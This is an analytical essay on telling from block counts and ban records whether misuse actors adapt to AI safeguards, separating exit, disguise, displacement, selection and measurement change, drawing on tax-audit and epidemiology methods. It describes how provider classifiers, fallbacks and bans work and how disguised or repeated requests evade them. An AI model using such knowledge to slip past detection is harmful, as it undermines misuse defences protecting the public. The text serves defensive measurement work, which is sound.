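# Inferring from outcome data whether misuse actors adapt to AI safeguards

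## Safeguard updates, outcome data and the meaning of adaptation

Companies that offer AI models to the public prohibit some uses, such as writing malware or developing biological weapons, and run automated systems to catch people who attempt them. A misuse actor is a person or organisation that tries to use an AI system for a prohibited purpose. Providers often revise their defences by retraining a classifier (a smaller AI model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and disallowed), rewriting the policy on what the main model refuses, or changing how they enforce the rules against accounts. Each dated change of this kind is a safeguard update.

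Suppose a provider tightens a classifier and blocked requests fall by half the next month. Some people may have given up. Others may be disguising the same requests so that the classifier misses them, or may have gone to a competitor. Perhaps nobody changed their behavior and the provider now counts blocks differently. The monthly total is consistent with any of these explanations, or several at once.

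The fall is also odd because a stricter classifier, given the same requests as before, should block more of them, including harmless ones. Anthropic reported such an effect when it added a classifier to its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks one reported method of bypassing the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. So if blocks halve after a provider tightens its classifier, either people's behaviour or the provider's counting method has also changed.

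### The path of a request

Providers combine several safeguards because each one misses something. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic gives a similar list for Fable 5 and adds access controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, gives a more detailed account.

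The model itself may refuse a request. OpenAI trained Astra to decline disallowed requests and to follow a stricter boundary for accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk, so two people who send the same words can get different results. A refusal is text in a conversation, and someone has to decide which responses count as refusals. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra's biology safeguards, counted full blocks and also "soft" refusals, which were answers that a jury of AI models judged not to answer the question in substance, so a different jury might have produced a different total.

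For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which read patterns in the model's internal computations as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast topical classifier also screens every conversation and sends material on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a slower "safety reasoner", which places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

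A classifier can produce a fairly detailed record. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that anyone can download. The classifier returns a verdict, the main policy category, a confidence score for that category and any other categories that apply. An operator can automatically block cases classified as cyber abuse with high confidence and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer. But when a classifier flags possible spam or malware, Anthropic sometimes adds instructions that steer the model's answer instead of blocking it, so a count of blocks would miss those cases.

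Blocks can also be very rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% (one in 2,000) on production traffic for one such system. When blocks are that rare, a few persistent accounts can change the monthly total substantially.

A misuse actor, like any other user, usually learns that a request was blocked at the same moment the provider records the block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier fires, the system by default re-runs the request on a less capable Opus model and shows a notice. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Developers who call the model directly get a stop reason instead, unless they have set up a fallback.

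Repeated flags can lead to a review of the whole account, first by automated systems and in some cases by people. OpenAI may respond with extra monitoring, stricter blocking settings, restricted access to the riskier capabilities, suspension or a ban. If the customer is an app with many users, it can attach a safety identifier to each one, which lets OpenAI act against one user without cutting off the rest. According to OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5, every later request from a blocked identifier returns an error, and OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. Reviews and bans produce records about accounts, and one person may have several accounts.

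### What goes unrecorded

An attempt is one request, or one linked series of requests, made for a prohibited purpose, whether or not anyone detects it. An automated script that sends hundreds of variants of one prompt counts as a single attempt, but it may produce hundreds of blocks in the provider's records. If the person running the script pauses it, the block count drops even though the number of misuse actors barely changes. False positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier blocks, also inflate the count.

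A detector's recall is the share of real misuse attempts it catches, and Anthropic acknowledges that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content. A missed attempt may stay in the provider's logs, where it looks like any other conversation, but possibly not for long. For business customers who previously had no data retention, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day limit on stored conversations with its most capable models. The company then deletes them unless its automated systems flagged the content or the law requires the company to keep it. Under this policy, most missed attempts are deleted, so a provider that builds a better classifier in the autumn cannot run it on the summer's traffic to find out what the old one missed.

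Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* points out that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so analysing each exchange alone and then discarding it is not enough to catch such misuse. The scheme Anthropic announced there lets customers keep the stored data in their own cloud and sends flags directly to them, without requiring review by Anthropic staff. It entered public beta in November 2026 (Kovacs 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The customer's staff decide whether a flag reflects real misuse, and Anthropic may never learn what they concluded.

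The provider has no record of attempts made elsewhere. In its data, a person who moves to another company's model, or to an open model on a private computer, looks the same as a person who gave up.

### Outcome data and process evidence

Safeguards mostly produce outcome data, which record results but not how the actor decided what to do. Examples include the monthly count of blocks and the risk ratings of banned accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their risk score also draws partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could shift the score even if the actors had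 not changed.

Process evidence shows how and why an actor changed its behaviour. It can be a log in which one account meets a block and then sends the same request under a new pretext, or a message in which one member of a fraud ring tells another to switch models because the old one keeps refusing. Such evidence can mislead because legitimate users also reword blocked requests all the time, as Anthropic advises them to, and because disguise may predate the update. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* covered cases in which users obscured the purpose of their research to get past safeguards, but those users may have done so from the start. To show a response to a particular update, the evidence has to include the actor's behaviour before it.

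### Adaptation and the changes that resemble it

Adaptation is a change in how an actor pursues its aim, made in response to a safeguard. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot outright for deceptive emails until an update blocks the request. He adapts if he then asks for a "customer notice" and edits the result himself. If he had changed his wording because he had found a new kind of victim, the log might look identical, but the change would not be adaptation because the safeguard did not cause it.

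Learning is adaptation in which an actor's attempts improve because of what earlier attempts revealed to the actor or to others it copies. A fraudster who notes which pretexts got an answer and reuses them has learned, and so has a stranger who copies his notes from a forum. Rewording a request at random after every block is adaptation, but it isn't learning if the fiftieth try is no more likely to succeed than the first.

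Displacement is adaptation in which the actor chooses to move to another model, account or provider, for instance by opening a second account the day after a ban. When the system reroutes a blocked request from Fable 5 to Opus, the logs record a change of model that the user didn't choose. An analyst who counted these changes as displacement would greatly overstate how much of it occurred.

Exit means that an actor stops trying. A teenager who asks for ransomware out of curiosity, sees the notice and never asks again has exited. A ban does not by itself produce exit, since the person can open another account.

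Selection is a change in the mix of actors or methods that occurs when some drop out and the rest behave as before. Suppose that most fraudsters make their requests openly and a few have always disguised theirs. If an update drives off the first group, nearly all the remaining attempts are disguised, and the average attempt looks more cunning than it did a month earlier, although nobody became more cunning. Selection is probably the alternative that is easiest to mistake for adaptation, because the content of the attempts does change.

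Measurement change means that the recorded numbers move because detection or counting changed, while behaviour did not. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to stop firing on everyday health and study questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. Moving the classifier's boundary was enough to produce this drop without any change in what users did. The update loosened the classifier, but tightening one could also lower a count. If the classifier fires on the first message of a conversation where it used to fire on the fifth, sixth and seventh, and the rest of the conversation then runs on Opus, the provider records one Fable 5 block instead of three.

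Several of these can happen in the same month. Statisticians call a cause or quantity identified when the data and stated assumptions leave only one explanation, or one value, possible. A halved block count alone is far from enough to identify a cause. If the provider could also establish that recall, the number of false positives and the number of blocks per attempt had stayed the same, the fall would identify a drop in attempts on its own service. It would not show whether the people behind those attempts had quit or gone elsewhere.

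### Why a provider needs to know

If the missing actors have exited, the safeguard worked, and the provider can leave it in place and turn to reducing false positives. If they have switched to disguised requests, recall has fallen, more attempts may be succeeding than before despite the halved count, and the provider has to retrain the classifier on the new disguises. If they have moved to other companies, the provider's own service is safer, but the danger to the public may be unchanged, and the other companies need a warning. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that can support both retraining and warnings. The team turns its findings into changes to classifiers and policies, and shares what it has learned with governments and other partners when relevant.

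If actors are learning by probing the safeguards, the provider has reason to make each probe less informative or more expensive. Anthropic already charges for some requests that it refuses before the model produces any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If the outcome data instead reflect selection, the remaining actors are those the update never affected, and investigators' time is better spent on them than on the majority who left.

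Mistakes in either direction do harm. A provider that mistakes a measurement change for a wave of new attacks may tighten its safeguards again and block more programmers and biologists for no benefit. If it instead concludes that misuse actors have left when they have only disguised their activity, it leaves a gap in its safeguards, and its own figures will look reassuring until the gap is closed.

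A finding from the autumn of 2026 has several possible explanations, with different implications for safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The actors used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs without permission), involved Fable or any other model of its class. By Anthropic's account, Fable launched with the strongest safeguards that the company had ever applied to a model. Misuse actors may have tried Fable, been blocked and settled for weaker models, in which case the safeguards on those models should be improved next. Some may instead have misused Fable without being detected, which would make its own classifiers the priority. The finding may also reflect Fable's limited availability. Fable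 5 came out on June 9, went offline on June 12 and returned on July 1, so the public could use it for only about two of the nine months.

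## Why the same outcome counts fit several explanations

A monthly block count mixes two quantities that a provider would like to know separately: how many attempts people made, and what share of them the classifier caught. Attempts come in types, such as plain requests and disguised ones, and a classifier catches some types more often than others. The expected number of blocks is

$$E[B] = \sum_k N_k \, r_k$$

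where $N_k$ is the number of attempts of type $k$, $r_k$ is the recall for that type, and the sum runs over all types. The formula assumes that each caught attempt produces exactly one block and that the classifier never blocks a harmless request. Real counts break both assumptions, which only adds unknowns.

With two types of attempt, the provider has one equation and four unknowns. If 750 people each face an 80% chance of a block, chance alone typically moves the monthly total of blocks by about 11, so a fall of several hundred is clearly not luck. Ten times as many users would make the total proportionally steadier, but the provider would still have four unknowns.

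OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a real total of this kind. From January to June 2026, the company sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the American reporting system for suspected child sexual exploitation. The figure comes without an estimate of recall or the number of users involved. If each report matched one attempt, the total would imply about 141,000 attempts at a recall of 0.9 and about 422,000 at 0.3.

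### Four worlds with 270 blocks

Suppose misuse actors make 1,000 attempts in the month before an update. Of these, 750 are plain, and the classifier catches 80% of them. The other 250 are disguised, and it catches none. The provider records 600 blocks, and the other 400 attempts (150 plain and 250 disguised) get through. In the month after the update, it records 270 blocks. At least four explanations fit that number.

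| World | Plain attempts | Disguised attempts | Recall on plain attempts | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 750 | 250 | 0.80 | 600 | 400 |
| Exit | 300 | 250 | 0.90 | 270 | 280 |
| Disguise | 300 | 700 | 0.90 | 270 | 730 |
| Displacement | 300 | 250 | 0.90 | 270 | 280 |
| Measurement change | 750 | 250 | 0.36 | 270 | 730 |

In the exit world, the people behind 450 plain attempts give up. In the disguise world, they learn to hide what they are asking for, and all 450 attempts get through. In the displacement world, they take the 450 attempts to another provider, whose classifier might stop them. In all three, the update raised recall on plain requests from 0.8 to 0.9, as intended.

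In the measurement-change world nobody changes anything. The provider has perhaps retrained the classifier to stop interrupting harmless work, and the new version also misses more of the harmful requests. (A switch from blocking some answers to steering them could give the same total.)

The number of attempts that get through falls by 30% in the exit and displacement worlds and rises by more than 80% in the other two. A provider that interprets 270 as a success would be right in the exit world but badly wrong in the disguise world.

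More than one explanation can also hold at once, since some of the 450 missing plain attempts may have ceased while others changed form or moved elsewhere. Even if the provider knew that recall on plain attempts was exactly 0.9, there would be 101,926 ways to divide the 450 attempts among exit, disguise and displacement, and each would produce 270 expected blocks. Newcomers could also make any number of disguised attempts, even ten thousand, without changing the count, because the classifier catches none of them.

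Reading the attempts would not settle which explanation is right, because the disguised share rises whether actors adapted or merely left. In the exit world, nobody changes method, but many of the plain askers leave. Through this selection, disguised attempts go from 250 in 1,000 (25%) to 250 in 550 (45%). If the provider's staff read a sample of only the attempts that got through, they would see a larger shift, from about 63% disguised to 89%. In the disguise world, the disguised share of all attempts rises to 70%.

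### The classifier as both intervention and instrument

A provider that updates a classifier and then counts blocks has changed both the safeguard and the way it measures the safeguard's effect. The new classifier may change what people do, and it certainly changes which of their requests are recorded. A change in the number of blocks could therefore reflect either or both.

*Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) lists this problem among nine threats to any before-and-after comparison and calls it "instrumentation". Campbell's example was Orlando Wilson's reorganisation of the Chicago police. Recorded thefts under $50 jumped after Wilson took over, because he had reformed the bookkeeping and officers began to log complaints they had previously left out. Recorded homicides hardly moved. Wilson had predicted the jump, but someone who saw only the theft figures could have taken it for a crime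 wave.

Campbell advised reformers to keep an imperfect measure unchanged, if they could, so that the figures before and after remained comparable. A provider can't simply do this, because its measure is the classifier it wants to change. It could run the old classifier silently beside the new one, but that would not hold recall constant, because the old classifier may also miss actors who change their wording in response to the new one.

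Germany's divorce law of 1900 is a closer parallel, because the reform itself altered the measure. The law changed the recorded divorce rate and made divorces a poorer guide to how many couples were in conflict or living apart. As Campbell argued, the change in the rate didn't show that marriages had become happier or more stable. A block count can likewise stop being a reliable measure when the blocking rule changes.

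An enforcer's records can also be influenced by how they are used. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens argued this about police statistics, which they also considered an inadequate measure of crime. A provider that publishes block counts as evidence of safety has a similar interest in how its staff count blocks.

Reports of child sexual exploitation show how much a change in reporting can change a total. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, received 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025 (*The Work Never Stops*, 2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to a law that widened the platforms' duty to report, and regards the new figure as a more realistic picture of the problem. It also received more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025. Amazon AI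 Services submitted 1.1 million of these, none of which contained information that investigators could act on. If Amazon changed its reporting practice, the national total could change by hundreds of thousands with no change in how people use AI.

Detection also affects how many people offend, so recall enters the block count twice. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, modelled an inspector who catches each offender with probability $p$. People offend only if their gain exceeds the expected penalty, so the share who offend, $F(p)$, falls as $p$ rises. The number of detections is

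$$D(p) = p \cdot F(p)$$

Under fairly mild conditions, the number of offenders caught first rises with the probability of being caught, $p$, and then falls. Suppose people's gains from offending are spread evenly between zero and the penalty, so that the share who offend is $F(p) = 1 - p$. Out of 100 people, 70 offend if the inspector catches 30% of offenders, and 30 offend if the inspector catches 70%. Both inspectors catch 21 offenders, so an outsider who sees only the detections cannot tell them apart, although 49 offenders escape the first and only 9 escape the second.

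The model assumes that offenders know their chance of being caught. This is roughly true of people who see a notice each time a classifier fires, but less true of someone making a first attempt. The model also assumes that the penalty is large enough to matter to offenders. If a block delays the user by only a few seconds, stricter detection may deter few people, and the count should mostly rise with recall.

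### New models and publicity

In the four worlds, the same people are present before and after the update. But providers often strengthen safeguards when they release a new model, and a new model attracts users. Suppose that 450 plain attempts stop, as in the exit world, while newcomers drawn by the release make 300. The classifier now catches 90% of 600 plain attempts and records 540 blocks. The provider would see blocks fall by only 10% and might conclude that the update had little effect, although it had stopped more than half of the original plain attempts.

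Anthropic's Fable 5 came back online in July with a newly added classifier, so any comparison of blocks in June and July would reflect the return of users as well as the classifier.

Publicity can instead raise the count. When a provider announces a stricter safeguard, or a news story describes how someone got past the old one, journalists, researchers and curious customers test it. Most have no prohibited purpose, so their requests are not attempts as defined here, but the classifier still blocks them. In the exit world, 330 blocked test requests would bring the total from 270 back to 600, and the update would appear to have had no effect. Publicity may also attract real misuse actors who had not known what the model could do.

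Campbell discussed similar problems in Connecticut's campaign against speeding. After traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, the governor ordered a severe crackdown. Deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he credited the campaign with saving 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that dry weather or wider use of seat belts might have contributed, and that public alarm at the record toll could have made drivers more careful. The year after a record is also usually lower anyway, because part of any extreme figure is chance. Using more years of data and figures from neighbouring states, Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had some effect, but that it did not account for the whole fall. A provider that tightens its classifier after an unusually bad month has the same difficulty in telling how much of any later fall the change caused.

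### Detection-controlled estimation

Economists who study tax evasion have long had to work with records that show only detected offences. In *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990), Feinstein developed a method for separating the violation rate from the detection rate. He applied a version of it to American tax returns in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991).

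The method uses two equations and fits them together. One describes how much income a taxpayer hides, given characteristics such as income, tax rate and whether the person owns a business. The other describes what fraction of the hidden income an examiner finds, given the complexity of the return, the examiner's grade and, where there are enough cases, the identity of the examiner. A return on which the examiner finds nothing may be honest, or it may hide evasion that the examiner missed. The model therefore assigns it the probability

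$$P(\text{nothing found}) = P(\text{no evasion}) + P(\text{evasion}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{evasion})$$

A computer then searches for the values that make the whole set of audit results most likely.

Estimates of undetected evasion rely largely on differences between examiners. If one examiner regularly finds twice as much hidden income as a colleague on comparable returns, the colleague is probably missing a good deal. Feinstein estimated separate detection rates for 43 examiners in each of 1982 and 1985 and found large differences among them. On average, they detected about half of the evasion. He estimated total evasion at about 1.95 times the detected amount, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4.

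The method needs something that affects detection but not violation, such as which examiner happens to receive the return. It also assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none. The analyst must choose mathematical forms for both equations, and the estimated overall level of evasion is sensitive to that choice.

Feinstein illustrated the danger with a model in which only the product of the average evasion rate and the average detection rate affects the data. If 40% of filers evade and examiners catch half of them, they catch 20% of all filers. They also catch 20% if 25% of filers evade and examiners catch 80% of those. Researchers can still use the model to tell whether one examiner is better than another, or whether one group evades more than another, but they cannot determine either average.

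Other mathematical forms do give an estimate of the averages, in effect because the model measures examiners against the best ones in the data. Estimates of how much evasion those best examiners caught ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. Some results also looked wrong. Tax specialists generally believe that false deductions are easier to find than hidden income, because deductions leave a paper trail, yet the model estimated a slightly lower detection rate for false deductions. Feinstein took this as a reason to be cautious about the absolute levels.

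An AI provider could try the same approach with classifiers or human reviewers of varying strictness in place of examiners. It could not use the safeguard update itself as the source of variation, because misuse actors see the effects of an update and can respond, so the update may change attempts and recall at the same time. Taxpayers file before they know which examiner they will get, so the examiner cannot affect what they hide. The provider would likewise need differences in detection that users could not notice, or could not react to in time. It would also have to allow for false positives, which the tax model rules out. If every reviewer missed the same disguise, comparing the reviewers would not reveal it.

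### Bounds instead of a single answer

A provider that cannot defend a single figure for recall may be able to defend a range. If overall recall after the update lies between 0.27 and 0.9, then 270 blocks imply between 300 and 1,000 attempts:

$$\frac{270}{0.9} = 300 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{270}{0.27} = 1{,}000$$

Between 30 and 730 of the attempts got through. This range is consistent with all four worlds, which have totals of 550 or 1,000 attempts, but it rules out a rise above 1,000.

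What the provider can conclude about the change in attempts depends on what it knew before the update. If it knew that its classifier had caught 60% of attempts, the earlier 600 blocks meant 1,000 attempts, and there were no more than that afterwards. If it knew only that recall had been between 0.27 and 0.9 in that month too, the earlier total could have been anything from 667 to 2,222. Attempts could then have fallen by as many as 1,922 or risen by as many as 333, so the provider could not tell whether they had gone up or down.

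Econometricians call this approach partial identification. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used it early in the pandemic, when testing was rare and missed some infections. By April 6, 2020, only about 0.5% of the population of Illinois had been tested. Without assumptions about the untested, the infection rate could have been almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

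They then added three assumptions they considered credible: that positive results were correct, that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative had been infected, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. The last was plausible because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. The range for Illinois shrank to between 0.1% and 51.7%, which is still very wide, but even wide ranges can rule things out. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, and the same reasoning showed that the death rate among all infected people was at most 8.6%.

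The assumption about untested people would help an AI provider much less. Suppose its staff review flagged conversations and confirm misuse in half of them. If unflagged conversations are no more likely to involve misuse, then at most half of them do. That limit is surely correct but too high to be of practical use. A provider needs direct limits on recall. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) does this for COVID-19 by bounding a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and how strongly testing favoured infected people. Its bounds were tight enough to rule out, fairly early on, that the disease was about as deadly as flu. The paper also shows that stronger assumptions narrow the range further but are harder to believe.

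Overall recall falls below its earlier 0.6 in all four worlds, even though the classifier is stricter. In the exit world, the classifier catches 270 of 550 attempts, or 49%. It has become better at catching plain attempts, but the people it caught most easily have left. A provider that thought it safe to assume overall recall was still at least 0.6 would wrongly lower the upper limit from 1,000 attempts to 450.

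### How far knowledge of recall can help

A provider can learn much more from the same counts if it measures recall independently, for instance by having staff review a random sample of conversations. Suppose it finds that recall on plain attempts was 0.8 before the update and 0.9 afterwards. The provider can then reject the measurement-change world, in which recall after the update would have to be 0.36. It can also conclude that plain attempts fell from 750 to 300, which is a real change in behaviour on its service.

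Detecting some of the disguised attempts would help further. If the classifier caught even a tenth of them and labelled them correctly, the provider would record about 25 such blocks in the exit world and about 70 in the disguise world. Counting blocks by type would then distinguish two explanations that the total could not. The comparison would hold only while the classifier kept catching a tenth of disguised attempts, and actors who invent new disguises may well lower that share.

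Another reason not to dismiss imperfect data is Campbell's view that a rival explanation undermines a finding only if it is plausible, not merely possible. A provider may be able to rule out some explanations by checking whether it released a model that month, whether its safeguards were in the news and whether anyone changed the counting rules. Disguise is harder to rule out, because misuse actors have an obvious motive for it and no block is recorded when it succeeds.

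Tax research provides some evidence that different methods of estimating the same hidden quantity can agree. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had estimated undetected evasion largely from a 1976 study in which examiners rechecked returns using records that ordinary auditors did not have. It estimated evasion by individuals who filed returns in 1982 at $46.2 billion, and Feinstein's statistical method gave $47 billion. He considered this a substantial reason for confidence in the general level of the estimates, and the IRS later adopted his approach. The IRS (2023) used detection-controlled estimation to adjust its projections of individual under-reporting for what audits miss, though it published no standard errors because the projections combine several methods.

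Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if both can miss the same kind of offence. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, examined 105,167 random audits from 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people across most of the income range had under-reported about 4% to 5% of their income. For the richest 0.01%, the figure was below 1%, so they appeared to be the most honest taxpayers.

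The researchers then looked at people who had disclosed hidden offshore assets during separate enforcement campaigns. The very rich were heavily over-represented in this group, and random audits had almost never detected their offshore evasion. Auditors also rarely examined the private businesses through which many rich people receive their income. When Guyton and colleagues corrected for such sophisticated evasion, estimated unreported income rose by a factor of 1.5 for the top 1%, but by less than 1.2 for the whole population. Like the 250 disguised attempts, offshore evasion had a recall near zero, and it stayed hidden until evidence came from outside the audits. An overall estimate of recall could therefore have been nearly right but still misleading about who was evading.

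Some questions can be answered with only a comparison. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) considers agents who may distort the diagnoses they report to a decision-making model. It proves that an agent's tendency to game the system cannot be determined from its reports, because the true diagnoses are unknown. But an analyst can rank the agents by that tendency under further causal assumptions. A provider might likewise be able to show that one group of accounts responded to an update more strongly than another without knowing how many attempts either group made. The groups would have to be comparable in everything else that affects their requests, which is hard to ensure when misuse actors choose their own accounts.

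Even a provider that knew its recall exactly couldn't tell exit from displacement, because it receives the same 550 attempts in either case. To learn whether the people behind the missing 450 had stopped or gone elsewhere, it would need evidence from other providers or from the people themselves.

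## Telling learning from repetition and selection

Suppose a provider could measure its classifier's recall exactly and found that, after an update, misuse actors got past the classifier more often every month. Learning could produce this trend, but so could actors trying more often, or the least capable actors giving up while the others carried on as before.

### Trying more often

A language model's answer to the same request can vary from one run to the next, so a request that fails once may succeed when someone sends it again. If each try has a fixed chance $p$ of success, and the result of one try has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

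$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer ($p = 0.05$), an actor who sends the same request 20 times ($k = 20$) has a 64% chance of getting at least one, even though the last try is no more likely to work than the first.

A provider that counts how many actors succeed at least once can mistake persistence for skill. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success. If each actor makes 10 tries in May and 20 in June, the share who succeed at least once rises from 40% to 64%. It would rise just as much if they still made 10 tries each but improved their chance per try to 9.75%. Only the improvement per try could be evidence of learning, so the provider needs to know how many tries the actors made.

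Persistence can still be a response to the safeguard. If an update halves the chance of success per try from 5% to 2.5%, an actor needs about 40 tries instead of 20 to get back to a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An actor who doubles their tries for that reason has adapted without learning anything about how to get past the classifier. The extra tries can take almost no effort if a script makes them.

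The formula overstates the value of repetition when the tries are not independent. A classifier that reads only the request will usually give the same verdict on the same text, so sending a blocked request twenty times will usually produce twenty blocks. The formula also overstates it when actors differ. If half of them have a 10% chance per try and the other half have no chance, the average is still 5%, but only 44% of the actors succeed within 20 tries.

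One check is to plot the success rate per try against the try number. Experiments with known attackers record every try, so researchers can draw this curve directly. For identical actors who only repeat themselves, the curve stays flat at 5%. In the mixed group, it falls from 5% on the first try to about 1% on the twentieth, because most of the capable actors have by then succeeded and stopped. A flat curve in the mixed group would suggest that the remaining actors were improving, since something must have offset the loss of the capable ones.

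### Outlasting the others

In the mixed group, success removes people from the data. If failure removes them instead, the success rate climbs although nobody improves. Imagine 100 actors, of whom half succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. Their skill never changes, and whoever fails leaves. On average, the next three rounds look like this:

| Round | Actors at 60% | Actors at 10% | Successes | Success rate |
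|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 35% |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 18.5 | 53% |
| 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 10.85 | 59% |

The same average counts could come from 100 identical actors who do learn. Each has a 35% chance of success in the first round, 53% in the second and 59% in the third, and, as before, any actor who fails leaves. On average, 35 reach the second round and 18 or 19 reach the third. Following each actor separately would not tell the two populations apart either, because in both an actor's record is a run of successes that ends with the first failure, and each length of run is as common in one population as in the other.

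Some series of success rates would rule out selection as the only cause. When actors who fail leave, selection among actors with fixed skills cannot lower the expected success rate. If the rates in the first two rounds are 35% and 53%, the highest expected rate that selection can produce in the third is about 77%, which would happen if roughly 13 of the 100 actors always succeeded and the other 87 succeeded a quarter of the time. In a much larger group, a third-round rate of 90% would therefore mean that the actors had improved, the classifier had become weaker or skilled newcomers had arrived. But fewer than 20 of the original 100 actors reach the third round, so chance alone could raise their rate well above 77%.

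Selection can also occur when nobody quits. Suppose 100 actors make 10 attempts each in one month, with a success rate of 35%. The next month, the skilled half are encouraged and make 20 attempts each, while the others lose heart and make 5 each. The success rate per attempt rises to 50%, although all 100 are still active and none has improved.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

Economists have a similar problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave two explanations. Unemployment may change a person's prospects, for example because skills fade without practice, which Heckman called true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting, unmeasured ways that made some of them more likely to be unemployed all along. This heterogeneity creates what he called spurious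 state dependence. He returned to the distinction in *Identifying the Hand of the Past* (1991). For misuse actors, learning is a form of true state dependence, while lasting differences in skill are heterogeneity.

The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If work experience improves a person's later prospects, a short-term programme that keeps people in work may reduce unemployment for years, but if people only differ in their prospects to begin with, the benefit ends with the programme. Similarly, a provider might hope that blocking an actor's early attempts will prevent him from developing the skill to make better ones. The early blocks have no such lasting effect if actors differ in skill but do not learn.

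Heckman illustrated the distinction with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. In one version, people's urns have different mixtures that never change. Someone who has drawn many red balls will probably draw more, but only because his urn had more red balls from the start. In another version, everyone begins with the same mixture, and each red draw adds red balls to that person's urn, which makes later red draws more likely.

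Spurious state dependence can look convincing, as in the example of the 100 actors. Suppose this time that those who fail stay and try again. Actors who succeeded in the first round succeed 53% of the time in the second, compared with 25% for those who failed. The difference arises only because most of the first group were skilled to begin with, but an analyst might take it as evidence that success teaches people how to succeed.

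Because the failures now remain in the data, the analyst can find the mistake. With fixed skills, the overall success rate stays at 35% in every round, whereas the identical learners' rate would rise from 35% to 53% to 59% if they all stayed. The order of each actor's results also helps. With fixed skills, about 16 or 17 of the 100 actors fail and then succeed in the first two rounds, and just as many succeed and then fail. Among the learners, about 34 fail and then succeed, but only 16 or 17 do the reverse.

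A yearly count of each actor's successes would not contain this information. Heckman recounts that statisticians studying accidents had the same problem. They tried and failed to tell from the distribution of accident counts whether having one accident made another more likely or whether some people were accident-prone. Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman showed in 1951 that the question required individual histories.

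With such histories, an analyst can compare each actor with his own past. Heckman wrote a simple version of this comparison as

$$d_{it} = \phi_i + \delta \sum_{t' < t} d_{it'} + u_{it}$$

In the misuse case, $d_{it}$ is 1 if actor $i$ succeeds on attempt $t$ and 0 if he fails, $\phi_i$ is his personal baseline, $\delta$ is the effect of each earlier success and $u_{it}$ is chance. If the analyst gives everyone the same baseline, the estimate of $\delta$ is too high, because skilled actors have more past successes and are more likely to succeed now. Heckman gave each person a separate baseline to correct this. A provider should probably count earlier attempts as well as earlier successes, since an actor can also learn from being blocked.

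In Heckman's own data on the employment of married women, methods that improperly handled differences between the women greatly overstated the effect of past work on current work. After he corrected for those differences, past work still made current work more likely among women past their childbearing years, but the effect was weak among younger women.

A personal baseline isn't always enough, because it may drift. Heckman found that the unmeasured differences between women tended to fade over time. In another of his urn schemes, someone regularly swaps some of the balls in each urn at random, regardless of what the owner has drawn. A fraudster who takes a programming course between attempts may improve in this way, without learning anything from the attempts.

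Everyone's chance of success can also change at once, for instance when the provider releases a new model with a weaker classifier. Comparing experienced actors with newcomers in the same month would help reveal such a change, since newcomers would benefit from it too. But newcomers may also do better because they have copied methods that others discovered. This copying counts as learning by the definition used here, although no individual's record shows improvement.

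The method also needs histories long enough to estimate an actor's chance of success at different stages, and the history of an account banned after three attempts is too short. Linking several accounts to one actor is hard too. If a banned fraudster opens a new account and the two aren't linked, the fraudster is counted as two people, one who quit and one who was unusually skilled from the start, which makes real learning look like selection.

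### What happened among traders

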